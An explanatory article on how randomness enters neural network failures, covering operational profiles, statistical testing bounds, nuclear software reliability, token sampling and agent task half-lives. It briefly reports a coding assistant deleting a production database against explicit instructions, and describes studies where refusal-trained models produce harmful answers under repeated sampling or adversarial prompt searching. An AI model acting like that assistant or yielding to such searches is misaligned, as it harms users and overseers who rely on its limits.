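# Sources of randomness in neural network failures: inputs, sampling and training seeds

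## Where chance enters when a neural network fails

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Some neural networks find objects in camera images, and the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants are neural networks too. All of them make mistakes, and the mistakes often look random from the outside. An assistant may answer one question correctly and a very similar one incorrectly, or give both a right and a wrong answer to the same question within an hour.

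Neural network failures can be random in several ways. Nobody knows in advance which input will arrive next. A language model picks its words partly at random. The computers that run the model can return slightly different results for identical requests. Training also involves random choices, so running the same recipe again would have produced a network with somewhat different faults. Software reliability engineers, machine-learning researchers and the people who assess aircraft and nuclear plants have each studied some of these sources of randomness, mostly in separate literatures and with slightly different terms.

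### Demands, failures and training runs

A demand is one occasion on which a user or another machine calls on a system to do its task. The word suits protection systems, such as the one that shuts down a nuclear reactor, because they act only when the plant needs them. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) count everything the software receives on such an occasion as one demand, including how the plant's readings change over time. A demand on a chatbot could be a single question, while a demand on an agent, a language model that acts through software tools, could be a whole job such as repairing a fault in a code base.

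A system fails on a demand when its response is unacceptable by somebody's standard. Littlewood and colleagues note that judging this typically requires a specification complete enough to assess the output on every possible demand. A reactor protection system may come close to having such a specification, but a general-purpose chatbot does not. Clear failures are still easy to find. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mention a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database against explicit instructions, and a New York City government chatbot that gave illegal business advice. Counting failures treats these the same as a wrong answer to a sum, so severity has to be analysed separately. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a system fails on one demand drawn from its operational profile, which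 is the set of probabilities with which different inputs occur in real use.

A training run is one execution of a training recipe, and it yields one set of weights. The run starts from random weights and adjusts them slightly after each small, random batch of examples. A tutorial, *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), attributes the differences between networks of identical design to the random starting weights and the random batches. Training can end at many local optima, and independent runs often reach different ones. The training seed is the number that fixes the random choices, so a new seed produces a new set of weights. Developers of large language models usually release the weights of only one of the many runs that the recipe allows.

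Language models add another source of randomness, called sampling. They produce text in tokens, each about the size of a word or part of one. Given the text so far, the model's weights determine a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature makes the draws more or less random. Because each token depends on the earlier ones, one unlucky draw near the start can spoil a long answer.

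Without sampling, a trained network in principle gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, describes a model that no longer learns in use as deterministic, so an input that once produced an incorrect response will produce the same incorrect response again. This is true of the mathematical function, but the hardware and software that run it can still introduce small differences, known as serving variation, even when sampling is off.

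### What a risk model does with a failure probability

Nuclear engineers have used such probabilities the longest. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a probabilistic risk assessment as an answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) illustrates the method with a parachutist. The jump from the aeroplane is the initiating event. If the main chute works, the jumper lands safely. If it fails, the jumper needs the reserve chute, and if that also fails, the jumper becomes a casualty. An event tree shows these possible sequences. For each failure in the event tree, a fault tree traces the causes, such as a broken rip cord or a dead battery, until the analyst reaches events for which failure data exist.

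The analyst then assigns a probability to each event, multiplies the probabilities along each path, and adds up the results for the paths that end badly. The probability on the second branch should be the chance that the reserve chute fails when the main chute has already failed. That can be far higher than the reserve's ordinary failure rate if, say, one careless person packed both.

A fault tree can include a neural network like any other component. Pai analyzes an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground, in which a network detects No Entry signs in forward camera images so that the system can warn the crew. Loss of the warning is classed as a minor hazard, with a tolerated probability of one in a thousand per flight hour. An earlier fault tree for the same system allotted 4 in 10,000 per flight to signs that the network component misses. Assuming an aircraft meets two such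 signs in an average four-hour flight, this comes to 2 in 10,000 per sign. The supplier would have to show that the component's miss rate stays below that figure. Until now, civil aviation has set such numerical targets for hardware and required a rigorous development process for software instead.

The tree holds one number per component. The arithmetic at that component is the same whether the 2 in 10,000 comes from a few signs that the network can never recognise or from a small chance of missing each sign.

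### The failure probability of one input on one model

To separate such cases, we can define p(x, w) as the chance that a model with weights w fails on a single attempt at input x. Repeated attempts keep x and w fixed, so only variation in sampling and serving can make their results differ.

If neither is present, p(x, w) can only be 0 or 1. Pai's definition of a failure probability is for this case. It assigns each input a 1 if the model's response is incorrect and a 0 otherwise, multiplies by the probability that the input occurs, and adds up the products over all inputs. The same sum appears in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) as the network's generalisation error, which that paper equates with the probability of failure on demand in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. A language model that gets a certain question wrong one time in four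 does not fit the scheme, because its score on that question is neither 0 nor 1. With p(x, w) = 0.25 in place of the score, the sum works as before:

R(w) = Σₓ Q(x) · p(x, w)

Here Q(x) is the probability of input x in real use, and R(w) is the probability of failure on demand of one particular trained model. A second average, over the models that training might have produced, gives the overall failure rate of the recipe:

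R = Σ_w P(w) · R(w) = Σ_w Σₓ P(w) · Q(x) · p(x, w)

P(w) is the probability that a run of the training recipe ends with weights w. Nobody could write this distribution down for a network with billions of weights, but we can estimate expected values under it by running the recipe many times with fresh seeds and averaging the results.

In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee introduced a model of failure in ordinary software that averages over the programs that might have been written. The model, which Littlewood and colleagues explain at length, has two sources of randomness. One is the selection of a demand, and the other is the creation of the program, which the model treats as a random selection from all programs that could ever be written. The chance that a program selected in this way fails on demand x is the difficulty of x, written θ(x). In the notation of *The Effect of Testing on Reliability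 of Fault-Tolerant Software*, a score function equals 1 if program π fails on demand x and 0 if it does not, and θ(x) is the average of the score over programs. For neural networks, the function p(x, w) corresponds to the score function, with weights in place of the program and with values between 0 and 1 allowed.

An invented example from Littlewood and colleagues shows that the two averages are equal. There are five possible demands and four possible programs. One demand makes up 99% of use, and every program handles it. The other four demands have probabilities of 0.001, 0.004, 0.0045 and 0.0005, and their difficulties are 0.1, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3. Weighting each difficulty by the probability of its demand gives an overall failure rate of 0.0058. The four programs have failure rates of 0.0055, 0.0085, 0.0085 and 0.0005, and the chances that a development team would write them are 0.1, 0.2,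 0.4 and 0.3. Weighting each program's failure rate by the chance that it is written also gives 0.0058.

No program in the example has a failure rate of 0.0058, and the two worst are seventeen times as likely to fail as the best. That number is the failure rate a customer who buys one program should expect before knowing which of the four rates it has.

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could estimate θ(x) for a real project, since this would take a large number of independently written programs. Estimating it is easier for neural networks, at least the smaller ones, because training a network fifty times takes computing time and electricity rather than fifty teams of programmers.

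### Chance and ignorance

Risk analysts also distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is uncertainty that a model treats as chance, and more knowledge would not remove it. The NRC's example is the number of times a pump will fail in a series of future trials. Evidence can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a fixed fact, such as the pump's underlying failure rate. The trials help to estimate that rate but do not determine it exactly, because another series might have gone differently.

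Machine-learning papers usually write "aleatoric" and draw the line in much the same place. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts variability due to inherently random effects with ignorance that further information could in principle reduce. The NRC adds that the distinction is "a modeling decision and not absolute". For a language model, the next draw of a token is most naturally aleatory and the value of p(x, w) epistemic, as with the pump. Training is harder to classify. *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators* (2026) lists random starting weights and the order of the training batches as epistemic, although a random number generator supplies both. This is reasonable because the weights are fixed once the run is over, and anyone with access can examine them.

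### Three systems with the same failure rate

Three imaginary systems make the differences concrete. Each fails on 1% of demands on average.

System A always fails on the same 1% of inputs, measured by share of real use, and never on any others, whichever training run produced it. It might be an assistant that cannot read one particular file format. The only randomness is in whether the next input falls in that 1%.

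System B fails with probability 1% on every input, and every training run of its recipe produces a model with this property. The randomness in its failures therefore comes entirely from token sampling.

System C comes from a training recipe in which one run in ten produces a model that always fails on a certain 10% of inputs. Those inputs are the same in every bad run. The other runs produce models that never fail.

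| System | p(x, w) | Failure rate of one trained model | Average over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 on a fixed 1% of inputs, 0 elsewhere | 1% in every run | 0.01 × 1 = 1% |
| B | 0.01 on every input | 1% in every run | 1 × 0.01 = 1% |
| C | 1 on a fixed 10% of inputs if the run was bad, otherwise 0 | 10% after a bad run, 0% after a good one | 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 1% |

For A, the failure term in the sum over inputs is 1 for 1% of demands and 0 for the rest, which gives 0.01. Averaging over runs doesn't change this because all runs are alike. For B, every term equals 0.01, so any average of them does too. For C, a failure requires both a bad run and a demand from the bad 10%. Each has probability 0.1, and the product is 0.01.

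Real systems will mix these patterns, and ordinary test scores do little to separate them. Rabanser and colleagues point out that two agents can have the same accuracy even though one keeps failing the same tasks and the other's failures are unpredictable, which is the contrast between A and B. The term "variance" can also mislead. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's errors into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. They measure variance by keeping one model fixed and varying the sampling and, on some tests, the worked examples in the prompt, whereas statisticians have traditionally retrained the model with other seeds or other data. Retraining would reveal the randomness in System C but nothing unusual in System B. Repeated sampling from one model would reveal the randomness in B, but a bad copy of C would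 look just like a system of type A with a larger blind spot.

The three systems respond differently to attempts to deal with their failures, whether by asking again after a wrong answer, testing before release or installing a second copy as a backup. In System C, the 1% failure rate is correct for the training recipe, but any one model from that recipe fails on either 10% of demands or none. For the owner of one model, the 1% reflects uncertainty about which kind they have, and a modest number of well-chosen tests could remove that uncertainty.

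## Random inputs and the reliability of deterministic software

Ordinary software is a simple example of a system that fails on a fixed set of inputs. A payroll program that miscalculates tax for one unusual pay date will do so every time it processes that date. Engineers call a repeatable fault like this a Bohrbug. Although the calculation involves no randomness, reliability engineers have for decades assigned failure probabilities to such programs, including those that protect British nuclear power plants.

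### How a deterministic program comes to have a failure probability

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) begins with a program whose output depends only on its input, so it either always fails or never fails on a given input. Inputs arrive at random, some more often than others, so the probability of failure on demand is the combined probability of the inputs on which the program fails.

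*Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, a chapter on the same mathematics, represents each run of a program as a ball in an urn. Each ball has a number that identifies the input, and is white if the program succeeded or black if it failed. A common input appears on many balls and a rare one on few. Somebody draws a ball without looking, notes its colour, puts it back and stirs. Balls with the same number always have the same colour, but the colour of the next ball drawn is still a matter of chance. If 3 balls in 10,000 are black, the probability of drawing a black one is 0.0003.

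The shares of the different numbers in the urn make up the operational profile. The NRC's *Development of Quantitative Software Reliability Models for Digital Protection Systems* (2013) gives a minimal example in which the input is 0 on 30% of occasions and 1 on the other 70%. A program that failed only on 0 would have a probability of failure on demand of 0.3. At a site where 0 made up only 1% of inputs, that probability would be 0.01, although the program would still fail on half of the possible inputs.

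A program's reliability depends on the distribution of its inputs as well as their range. This point came up in a mailing-list thread among safety engineers, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, in reply to a participant who suggested that anyone who could cover every possible input could truly measure a program's reliability, for instance as the percentage of inputs that lead to failure.

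One program can also face several profiles at the same site. *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System* (Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues, 2017) compares two nuclear plant accidents, a loss of coolant and a steam generator tube rupture. They produce different patterns of temperature and pressure and exercise different parts of the protection software, so the software may be more likely to fail in one than in the other. An event tree should therefore have a separate failure probability for each kind of accident.

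### How many failure-free demands a claim needs

If every demand is an independent draw from a fixed profile, the successes and failures form a Bernoulli process, like repeated tosses of one biased coin. Let p be the probability of failure on demand, which is the quantity written R(w) for a neural network. The chance that the program gets through n demands without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A tester who has seen n demands and no failure wants to rule out high values of p. At 95% confidence, the tester rules out every value that would have made such a clean record a 5% chance or less. The bound is the value of p for which

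(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln(0.05) is −2.996, so n is about 3/p. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05, and ln(0.01) is −4.605, so n is about 4.6/p.

| Claimed bound on p | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence | Failure-free demands for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
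| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

These figures appear in Annex D of IEC 61508-7, part of the international standard for safety-related electronic systems. They are rounded, and the exact numbers for a bound of 1 in 100 are 299 and 459. If the program fails once during the tests, the tester can still claim a bound, but needs about 4.7/p demands instead of 3/p at 95% confidence. For software that runs continuously, hours of operation replace demands, so a claim of at most one failure in 100,000 hours requires 300,000 hours without a failure.

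Ladkin and Littlewood read 95% confidence as a chance of more than 19 in 20 that the software meets the requirement. Strictly, this reading requires a prior, which is an opinion about p formed before the tests. The uniform prior, a common choice, treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n demands without a failure, the chance that p exceeds a bound b is then (1 − b)ⁿ⁺¹, and the sample sizes hardly change.

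IEC 61508 sets a reliability target for each safety function. It recommends development methods for the software but does not require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets its share of the target. Ladkin and Littlewood knew of very few cases in which a developer had adequately demonstrated this to an assessor.

### Conditions that the calculation needs

The warning is for developers who want to "put in the numbers" from past operation and read off a safety level. The formula holds only if the testing resembles drawing balls from an urn.

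Demands have to be independent, so the program must start each one in the same internal state. Many reactor protection systems meet this condition because they reset after each use. By contrast, the Linux kernel leaves part of its working memory uncleared at start-up and seeds its random number generator from whatever is there, so one session can influence the next. Memory within a single demand does no harm. For example, a function that detects a rapid rise in temperature has to remember earlier readings, but an analyst can treat the whole sequence of readings as one input.

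Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the profile in future use be identical to the profile in the records, not merely similar. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which it stops doing its normal job. Suppliers' operating records usually leave these episodes out. If ordinary operation at a new site sometimes produces that combination, the software will fail there, even though the old and new profiles differ only in that combination.

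This is stricter than the mathematics requires when the difference can be bounded. If a share d of demands moves to inputs that the tests did not cover, the probability of failure rises by at most d. But d is often large compared with the claimed failure probability. Suppose 30,000 demands without a failure support a bound of 1 in 10,000, and 1 in 1,000 demands at the new site is of a kind absent from the tests. If the software fails on all of those, its failure probability could be eleven times the tested bound.

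Some failure-free records cannot support any reliability claim. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client with about 100 million failure-free hours on a real-time operating system, far more than the table for continuous operation requires. The system does not reset between tasks, so one independent trial is a whole run from start-up to shut-down, and its input is everything the system received during that run, including the relative timing. Such a sequence would almost never occur twice, and they could not see how anyone would show that future inputs will follow the same distribution.

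The tester also has to notice every failure. One failure can hide another, and people overlook failures or never learn of them. A tester who notices only half of all failures, and has seen none in 3,000 demands, can claim an upper bound on the failure rate of 2 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. Recording a success as a failure makes the program look less reliable than it is.

Software can also fail because of a condition that nobody thought of as an input. The developer of a moderately critical program assured its assessors that the team had explicitly avoided any dependency on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended. Years of records from places with good GPS reception would not have revealed the dependency.

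Finally, p must stay constant. Strictly, any change to the software starts the count again, because the new version may fail on different inputs.

Ladkin and Littlewood also require the program to be deterministic, but the formula holds without this assumption. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* handles a program with one random step by treating what follows the step as several programs, one for each outcome. If the random step is independent from one demand to the next, each demand still has a fixed overall chance of failure. The 3/p rule therefore applies to a language model that samples its answers, provided that testers send it fresh inputs from the profile rather than repeating a few prompts.

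### How nuclear analysts adopted software failure probabilities

As the original analogue instruments in nuclear plants became obsolete, operators began replacing them with digital equipment, and risk analysts had to decide how to represent the software in their fault trees. The NRC had encouraged probabilistic risk assessment since 1995, but it licensed digital systems by engineering criteria that involve no probabilities. It funded Brookhaven National Laboratory to work on the problem.

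*A Review of Software-Induced Failure Experience* (Chu, Martinez-Guridi and colleagues, 2006) examines software failures in nuclear plants and other industries. It describes how developers introduce errors at each stage of a project and how some survive testing. Such an error lies dormant until the state of the plant creates the specific conditions that trigger it. Redundant channels often run the same or similar software, so a single trigger can disable all of them at once, which is called a common-cause failure.

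In 2008, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had Brookhaven National Laboratory convene specialists in software reliability and risk assessment to establish a "philosophical basis" for including software failures in reliability models of digital systems. The panel concluded that software failure is "basically a deterministic process", but that people model it with probabilities because they know too little to account for all the variables that define it. The panel also agreed that software does fail, and that its failure rates are meaningful and can be used in these models.

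The panel's statement bases the probability of failure on ignorance, whereas Chu and colleagues (2017) base it on the plant's operating conditions. The software's faults are fixed, but operating conditions follow a random process, so failures that depend on those conditions are random too. The two accounts differ if somebody finds out exactly which inputs a program gets wrong. On the 2017 account, failure would still have a probability, because nobody can predict when a pipe will break. In the terms of risk analysis, uncertainty about the next demand is aleatory, while uncertainty about the value of p is epistemic, and testing can settle it.

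To try out the measurement, Brookhaven and Idaho National Laboratory tested a control system at the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho that, among other tasks, signals a reactor shutdown when conditions in an experimental cooling loop become abnormal. Chu and colleagues took the profile from the reactor's existing risk assessment. They selected the top 200 combinations of component failures that would call for a shutdown and drew 10,000 cases from them in proportion to their frequencies. They also drew the details of each case at random, such as how long a flow-control valve took to close, which could be 15 to 45 seconds. A physical simulation of the loop turned each case into a stream of sensor readings, and a test computer fed these to the control system.

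In the first run, 964 shutdown signals came early and 27 late. After the team removed artificial noise from the simulated readings, recalibrated the equipment and ran the scenarios again, 16 signals were early and 45 late. The team traced these to small inaccuracies in the modules that convert analogue signals, and counted no failures. With a uniform prior, 10,000 tests without a failure give an average estimate of about 1 in 10,000 for the failure probability p, which was the system's reliability goal. An upper bound would be a stronger claim, but at 95% confidence the same tests show only that p is below about 3 in 10,000. The team would have needed 30,000 tests without a failure to reach the goal with that confidence.

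According to the NRC's *Certification of the Minutes of the Meeting of the ACRS Subcommittee* (2015), the control system gave no shutdown signal in one test when it should have, and about 100 repeats of the same test did not reproduce the failure. The 2017 report attributes the failure to the setup of the test equipment. Counting it as a genuine failure would have doubled the average estimate to 2 in 10,000 and raised the 95% bound to 4.7 in 10,000.

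The profile also rested on assumptions. All the scenarios started with the reactor at full power, and the team used uniform distributions for details such as valve closing times because it had not analysed how the real components fail. Chu and colleagues consider the effect of such simplifications difficult to quantify. In later work, Idaho National Laboratory's *Quantitative Risk Analysis High Safety* (2024) presented a way to analyse common-cause failures of software from limited data.

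### The objection that software does not fail randomly

At a November 2014 meeting of the advisory subcommittee, several members disagreed with the panel's view. They objected to the researchers' definition of a software failure, partly because it did not seem to allow for software being deterministic. Their worry has some force. Two identical pumps in identical conditions will wear out at different times, but two copies of a program that receive identical inputs from the same starting state will either both fail or both succeed. If a failure probability has to describe a tendency of the object itself, then a program, unlike a pump, does not have one.

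The probability is a property of the program and its profile together. The randomness comes from the next demand. For a reactor protection system, that means pipe breaks and pump failures, which engineers have long treated as random. At the same meeting, the subcommittee's chairman, John Stetkar, argued that analysts need to determine what counts as undesired behaviour and how often it occurs, but do not need to know the internal state of every component.

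The objection does identify a real difference in how failure rates can be used. A pump's failure rate carries over reasonably well to another plant with similar conditions, while a program's can change completely with its inputs. Adding a second copy is also much less useful for software. The NRC's 2013 report assumes that redundant channels running the same software all fail together, though it adds that this may be too pessimistic when the channels run different software. Members of the subcommittee wanted safety systems to follow principles such as redundancy, independence and simplicity, and the NRC's staff agreed that probabilistic results could not replace those principles.

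### Why testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates

The number of tests needed is inversely proportional to the claimed failure rate. A report from the Finnish nuclear regulator, STUK, quotes a national requirement that a reactor's emergency shutdown fail on fewer than 1 in 100,000 demands "with a good confidence". If that means 95% confidence, showing it by testing alone would require 300,000 demands without a failure. At ten minutes per simulated accident, one test rig would take nearly six years to run them.

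The usual target for catastrophic failures of civil aircraft systems is one per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years, and a failure during the test would lengthen it.

Two 1993 papers examined this problem in depth: *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by Ricky Butler and George Finelli. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a system that has run for some time without a failure has only about an even chance of running for as long again without failing.

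The Bernoulli model with a uniform prior gives the same result. Averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1, the chance of n clean demands is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of 2n clean demands is 1/(2n + 1). The chance of another n clean demands after the first n is the second figure divided by the first:

(n + 1) / (2n + 1) ≈ 1/2

Butler and Finelli considered whether using several separately written versions of a program could avoid the difficulty. If the versions failed independently, combining modestly reliable versions would produce a very reliable system. But they concluded that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates, and that arguments without experiments are too weak to justify assuming it.

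Ladkin and Littlewood note that assessors usually also need to know a program's design and requirements, though this knowledge is rarely enough alone either. Brookhaven tried to turn expert judgments of development quality into a prior for the failure probability p, which test results would then update. A statistical model would convert the judgments into a number of remaining faults, and then into a failure probability. The advisory subcommittee was sceptical because experts may be biased and it is hard to infer a failure probability from a number of faults.

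Analysts can also reduce the amount of testing by setting a less strict reliability target for the software. If a plant has another means of shutting down that does not share the software's faults, the fault tree may require only that the software fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands, and 3,000 test demands without a failure are enough. The NRC's 2013 report proposes deriving the software's target in this way from a risk target for the whole plant.

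### Estimating a classifier's failure rate from its profile

A trained image classifier fits the same model because it makes the same error whenever it gets the same image. Pai's No Entry sign detector has to miss fewer than 2 in 10,000 signs. To show this with 95% confidence, the supplier would need to test it on about 15,000 signs without a miss, or about 23,000 for 99% confidence. The images would have to come from the operational profile, with the weather, lighting, viewing angles and airports that aircraft encounter. A test on 15,000 photographs of one sign in sunshine would only support a claim about that sign in sunshine.

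Collecting so many labelled images is expensive, so researchers have looked for other evidence. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* combines operational data with partial prior knowledge, such as verification results from development. Many priors are compatible with this partial knowledge, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic prediction. This guards against predictions that rest mainly on an assessor's optimistic prior, although the partial knowledge still has to be sound.

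Xingyu Zhao, Wei Huang and colleagues used the operational profile more directly in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (2021). The exact same image almost never occurs twice, so they couldn't estimate the profile by counting how often each image appears. Instead, they divided the space of possible images into small cells and estimated, for each cell, the probability that an input falls in it and the proportion of it that the network misclassifies. They multiplied these two numbers for each cell and added up the products to get the probability of misclassification per input.

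With cells, the assessor can run more tests where real inputs are common. The method assumes that all images in a cell have the same correct label, which limits the size of the cells. The number of cells is then a problem, because even if each pixel of a 28-by-28 image could only be light or dark, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations, a number with 237 digits. Zhao and colleagues demonstrate the method on simplified cases and acknowledge that it scales poorly and that labelled data are scarce.

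### Why a language model's profile is hard to state

Language models have even more possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of just 20 tokens, and real prompts can include whole documents. Similar prompts also can't be assumed to have the same correct answer, since adding the word "not" to a question can reverse the answer.

However, the tester only has to draw inputs from the profile to use the Bernoulli calculation, and doesn't have to write the profile down. A company that runs a chatbot can sample 3,000 recent requests at random from its logs, have people check the answers, and claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 if every answer is acceptable. The claim covers that chatbot's users during the period of the logs.

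Extending this approach further is harder. Before release there are no logs from which to estimate the profile of inputs. One model may serve a tutoring service, a law firm and a coding tool, each with its own profile, and users change what they ask for as they discover what the model does well. In a conversation, later inputs depend on the model's earlier answers, so replacing the model also changes the profile. Without a complete specification, checkers will also count as a success any wrong answer they fail to detect.

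Benchmark scores also depend on which questions the benchmark's compilers choose, and these may look nothing like the inputs a model receives in actual use. A model that fails on 5% of a benchmark's questions could have a much higher or lower failure rate in a particular product.

Deliberate attacks violate the assumptions of the random-input model most severely. Someone trying to make a chatbot produce dangerous instructions keeps changing the prompt until one works, rather than drawing prompts at random. Even if the chatbot failed on only one in a million ordinary requests, the company could infer little from that rate about how long the attacker's search would take.

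## Random sampling from the same prompt

When a language model samples its answers, the same prompt can produce both right and wrong answers, depending on the software's random draws. The urn in the previous section does not allow for this, because balls with the same number always have the same colour.

### From scores to a token

At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Engineers call these scores logits. The software turns them into probabilities with the softmax formula, in which T is the temperature:

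P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. A low temperature magnifies the differences between scores and gives more of the probability to the highest-scoring tokens.

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 0. At temperature 1, the two exponentials are 7.39 and 1, so the second token has a probability of 1/8.39, or 11.9%. At temperature 0.5, the scores double to 4 and 0, and the second token's probability falls to 1.8%. This probability approaches zero as the temperature does. The formula is undefined at temperature zero because it would divide by zero, so the software instead takes the highest-scoring token at every step, which is called greedy decoding.

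To draw a token, the software generates a random number between 0 and 1. In the example at temperature 1, it picks the first token if the number is below 0.881 and the second otherwise.

At temperature 1, the software samples from the model's learned probabilities unchanged. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) notes that this can produce degenerate text, because very improbable tokens are occasionally sampled. Many systems therefore remove improbable tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold.

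The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) starts from this product. Sampling at temperature 1 produces each possible answer with exactly this probability. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calls greedy decoding myopic because it takes the most probable next token without regard to what follows, and so can miss the most probable whole answer.

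### Failures at temperature zero

With greedy decoding (temperature zero), each input either always fails or never fails, apart from the serving variation that the next section covers. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, each a single token. A model that gives the wrong answer 30% of the time at temperature 1 will never give it under greedy decoding, while a model that gives it 60% of the time will always give it.

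The effect on the overall failure rate depends on the mix of questions. If nine questions in ten are of the 30% kind and one in ten is of the 60% kind, the failure rate is 33% with sampling and 10% with greedy decoding. If the two kinds are equally common, the rate is 45% with sampling and 50% with greedy decoding.

An input that fails on most samples doesn't always fail at temperature zero. A right answer with a probability of 40% is still the most likely one if the other 60% is spread over many wrong answers, so an input that fails 60% of the time under sampling may never fail at temperature zero. The opposite can happen when an answer has several tokens. Suppose an answer begins with token A 60% of the time and with token B otherwise. Answers that begin with B are always right, and those that begin with A go wrong at the next token 55% of the time. Sampling then fails on 0.6 × 0.55 = 33%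 of attempts, but at temperature zero the model picks A, then the wrong token, and fails every time.

*The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tested Microsoft's Phi-4 on writing nested expressions out as text and recovering them. It got 35.7% right at temperature zero, 30.7% at 0.4 and 13.9% at 1. Accuracy on deeply nested expressions fell from 34.6% to 12.7%, while accuracy on shallow ones stayed between 53% and 63%. Deep expressions presumably take more tokens to write, so sampling has more chances to introduce an error. *NovelAPIBench* (2026), a test of how coding models use unfamiliar programming interfaces, also found lower pass rates with sampling. Failures tended to recur on the same tasks but often took a different form from one attempt to the next.

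*Scrouting* (2026) found the reverse with a model that searches a code repository for the files a coding agent will need. On 450 tasks, the model found the right files at a rate of 0.11 with greedy decoding and 0.31 with one sampled answer at temperature 0.9. It returned a list of files on 21% of tasks with greedy decoding and on 72% with sampling, and the sampled lists were only slightly worse. Many of the tasks that often failed with sampling failed every time with greedy decoding.

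Testing with greedy decoding can also miss failures that users will encounter when a model samples its answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models that their developers had trained to refuse such requests. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

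Another model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes matter at this scale. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the tested model never misbehaved. The judge seems to have been more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers, since the same error rate would have produced a figure well above Olmo's 17.9%.

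### How small chances add up over a long answer

If every step of an answer has a small chance q of an error that ruins it, and the steps are independent, an answer of n steps fails with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a model has an independent 0.1% chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. To complete 1,000 steps without an error 90% of the time, the model would need an error rate of about 1 in 9,500 per step.

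This is the previous section's formula for failure-free demands, applied to the steps within a single demand. It overestimates failures when the model can recover from errors. If nine in ten errors can be corrected later in the answer, the 63% falls to about 10%. The risk also varies between steps. *Control the Temperature* (2025) defines the sampling risk of a step as the accuracy of decoding greedily from that point, minus the average accuracy when the next token is sampled and the rest are decoded greedily. This risk is high at some sensitive positions, perhaps including digits in a calculation, and could be nearly zero where the choice is between two synonyms.

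### The half-life of an AI agent

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford applied the same idea to whole tasks. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, had tested them on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long people took to do each one. Agents succeeded less often on tasks that took people longer. Ord proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning a fixed chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. The success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope:

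S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, and h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work would have a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

Ord reasoned that a long task is a chain of subtasks that must all succeed. The model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for higher reliability. For 80% success, a task can be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times as long as for 50%. METR had measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, a ratio of 0.25. For 99% success, the predicted length is about 1/70 of the half-life, which is less than a minute for that agent.

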